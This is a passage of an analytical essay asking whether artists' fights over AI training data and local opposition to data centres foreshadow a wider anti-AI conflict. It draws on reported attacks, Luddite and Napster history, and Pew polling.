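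Some groups went further in the autumn. In September, people ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti urging others to burn data centres, according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026). In November, protesters broke into a Microsoft construction site in the Netherlands, during a week when activists planned 16 protests across 16 countries (International Business Times, *Backlash Against Data Centers Grows. Protesters Broke Into a Microsoft Construction Site*, 2026). The protest turned violent and ended in hundreds of arrests, according to Tom's Hardware (*Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*), though not everyone arrested was necessarily violent.

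Attacks on people are a separate matter. On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt. Four days later, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Investigators found writings in which he warned that AI would probably lead to human extinction. *Beyond Misuse* stresses that no court had yet established these allegations. In July a judge was still setting a date for his preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show enough evidence for a trial, and details had emerged about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears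 in court* (2026)).

In the same week, anarchist cells claimed responsibility for arson attacks on a technology centre under construction in Pisa and on electrical facilities near Bourges in France. According to ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, they were denouncing the links between technology, research and warfare.

None of these attackers is known to have complained about training data. Their reported motives also differ, so the attacks are poor evidence of a single movement turning violent. Lubrano (2026) points out in *A Silent Escalation* that violence against technology is decades old.

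Researchers nevertheless see a risk. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found an association between fear of technology and support for political violence among US adults. But saying in a survey that violence can be justified is very different from committing it. Abrams notes in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026) that many of Gibson's constituents objected loudly to the data centre and only one person turned to violence.

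A New York police intelligence report warned that widespread AI adoption might lead to large protests that turn into unrest, according to documents described in SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track Anti-Tech Extremism as AI Backlash Grows*. *Beyond Misuse* argues that treating scepticism about AI as extremism would make violence more likely. It finds that similar grievances have led to violence when people felt real harm and saw no legitimate way to get redress, and argues that both conditions are increasingly present. Opponents of data centres do seem to have a legitimate way to get redress, since they won 46 of 47 votes. The lack of redress fits better for people who fear extinction or lose their jobs, because town councils can't help them.

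Tactics in the data disputes have become harsher only in a limited sense. Poison Fountain is more aggressive than Glaze or Nightshade, but different people launched it, with different aims. Artists and publishers kept suing and negotiating.

### What the Luddites won

Commentators often compare opponents of AI to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. In *The Machine Breakers* (1952), the historian Eric Hobsbawm argued that many such workers broke machines, raw materials or finished goods to put pressure on an employer in a pay dispute, rather than out of blind hostility to technology. He called this "collective bargaining by riot". Nottinghamshire's stocking knitters, for example, had used knitting frames for generations. They objected to employers who cut pay, hired untrained workers and used wide frames to make shoddy stockings, and they often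 spared the frames of employers who paid the usual rates.

Hobsbawm thought this kind of pressure worked at least as well as anything else available before national trade unions. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised pay. Workers who wanted to keep out a new machine altogether had less success, though they sometimes delayed it in one district. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate the knitters' trade. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

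Farm labourers later had more success in the Swing riots of 1830, when they destroyed hundreds of threshing machines that had taken away much of their winter work. Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in 1969 that they were the most effective machine-breakers of the century, because farmers were slow to bring the machines back. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* (2020) found more riots where threshing machines had spread, and fewer where labourers could find other work nearby. If the same holds for AI, the size of the conflict will depend less on how developers collect data than on whether people like Mignon Zakuga can find other work after they lose commissions.

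The comparison between Luddites and data owners fails in several places. Smashing a frame stopped it producing stockings, but a developer can discard a poisoned picture and train on another. The Luddites lived near the machines and their neighbours often refused to inform on them, whereas illustrators are scattered and mostly strangers. Most Luddites couldn't vote and the law banned their unions, so they had a better excuse for sabotage than people who can sue, strike or lobby. But illustrators have a stronger complaint in one respect, because AI developers, unlike the makers of stocking frames, built their product by copying the work of the people it threatens.

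Opponents of data centres resemble the Luddites more closely because they have something physical nearby to obstruct, but they can also use votes and planning rules. *Beyond Misuse* places the Luddites in the same series as Theodore Kaczynski, who mailed bombs to scientists and airline executives. Some Luddites did kill people, including the mill owner William Horsfall in 1812. But most wanted better terms from their employers, whereas Kaczynski wanted industrial society to collapse.

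### How file-sharing ended

Fights over copying don't always grow into lasting, wider conflicts. In 1999 a start-up called Napster let people swap music files for free. Record companies sued it within months, and it shut down in 2001. The companies then sued tens of thousands of individual users, while other file-sharing services took Napster's place. The fight also produced a political party, Sweden's Pirate Party, which won 7.1% of the country's vote in the 2009 European election but lost its seats in 2014.

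By then the record companies had stopped suing listeners and had licensed their catalogues to subscription services such as Spotify, which offered almost any song legally and more conveniently. US recorded-music revenue fell from \$14.6 billion in 1999 to about \$7 billion in the mid-2010s, then recovered to \$17 billion in 2023. After inflation, that is still much less than in 1999.

Many musicians did not benefit when the conflict over copying music ended. Since 2024, Spotify has paid nothing for recordings played fewer than 1,000 times a year. The dispute had shifted from copying to how to divide the money, which received less newspaper coverage and led to no new political parties.

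AI licensing could develop as music streaming did. Record companies and large publishers have begun to sign deals, and each deal takes a well-funded opponent out of the conflict. Illustrators might get as little from licensing as obscure musicians get from Spotify, but without rich allies they would find it harder to keep fighting in court. However, developers are under less pressure to settle with everyone than Spotify was, because they already have most of the pictures they need, while Spotify couldn't launch without the record companies' songs.

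### The case that nothing wider is coming

One reason to doubt that these disputes foreshadow a wider conflict is that people keep using AI. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The Reddit group PoisonAI has a tiny following by comparison, and many of its members are there for the jokes.

Public worry about AI in the United States has not risen much lately either. Pew asks adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026. The number of data-centre bans rose sharply while this share hardly moved, so the bans probably reflect local building plans and better-organised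 opposition more than a general turn against AI.

People's objections also depend on how companies use AI. Pew surveyed 3,488 US adults on the same dates and found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis, while 30% were comfortable. But most were open to it in some medical and administrative work if a person checks the result (*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, by Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026). Rules on how companies use AI might satisfy these people.

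Heavy use of AI is weaker evidence of contentment than it looks. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young American adults are the most likely to expect AI to harm society and themselves. Yet when Pew asked in 2025, they were also much more likely than older people to have used ChatGPT. People can depend on a product and still vote against the company that makes it. Licences for training data also won't ease concern about jobs. That concern is rising in the United States, and in Pew's survey of 37 countries more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth, as Lippert reports.

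A wider conflict over AI has therefore already begun, and the data disputes are one part of it but not its source. It is still unclear whether they will merge with the other parts, and some future events would be good evidence either way.

| What to watch | Would suggest one growing conflict | Would suggest separate disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Artists' unions and data-centre opponents fund or endorse each other's campaigns | Each group keeps its own demands |
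| Licensing | Creators keep resisting after publishers and record companies settle | Lawsuits and poisoning decline as deals spread |
| Data centres | Towns extend their pauses even when companies offer to cover the costs | Pauses expire once towns have rules and benefits |
| Work | Unions outside the arts strike over AI and demand a say in training | Contracts settle each trade's own complaint |
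| Opinion | Pew's 52% rises well above its level since 2023 | It stays flat or falls |

The most informative test would come if states or the federal government took away towns' power to refuse data centres. Residents who objected would then be much like illustrators, unable to block what they oppose. If they responded by joining other opponents of AI, it would seem more likely than it does now that the illustrators' resistance foreshadowed a wider conflict.
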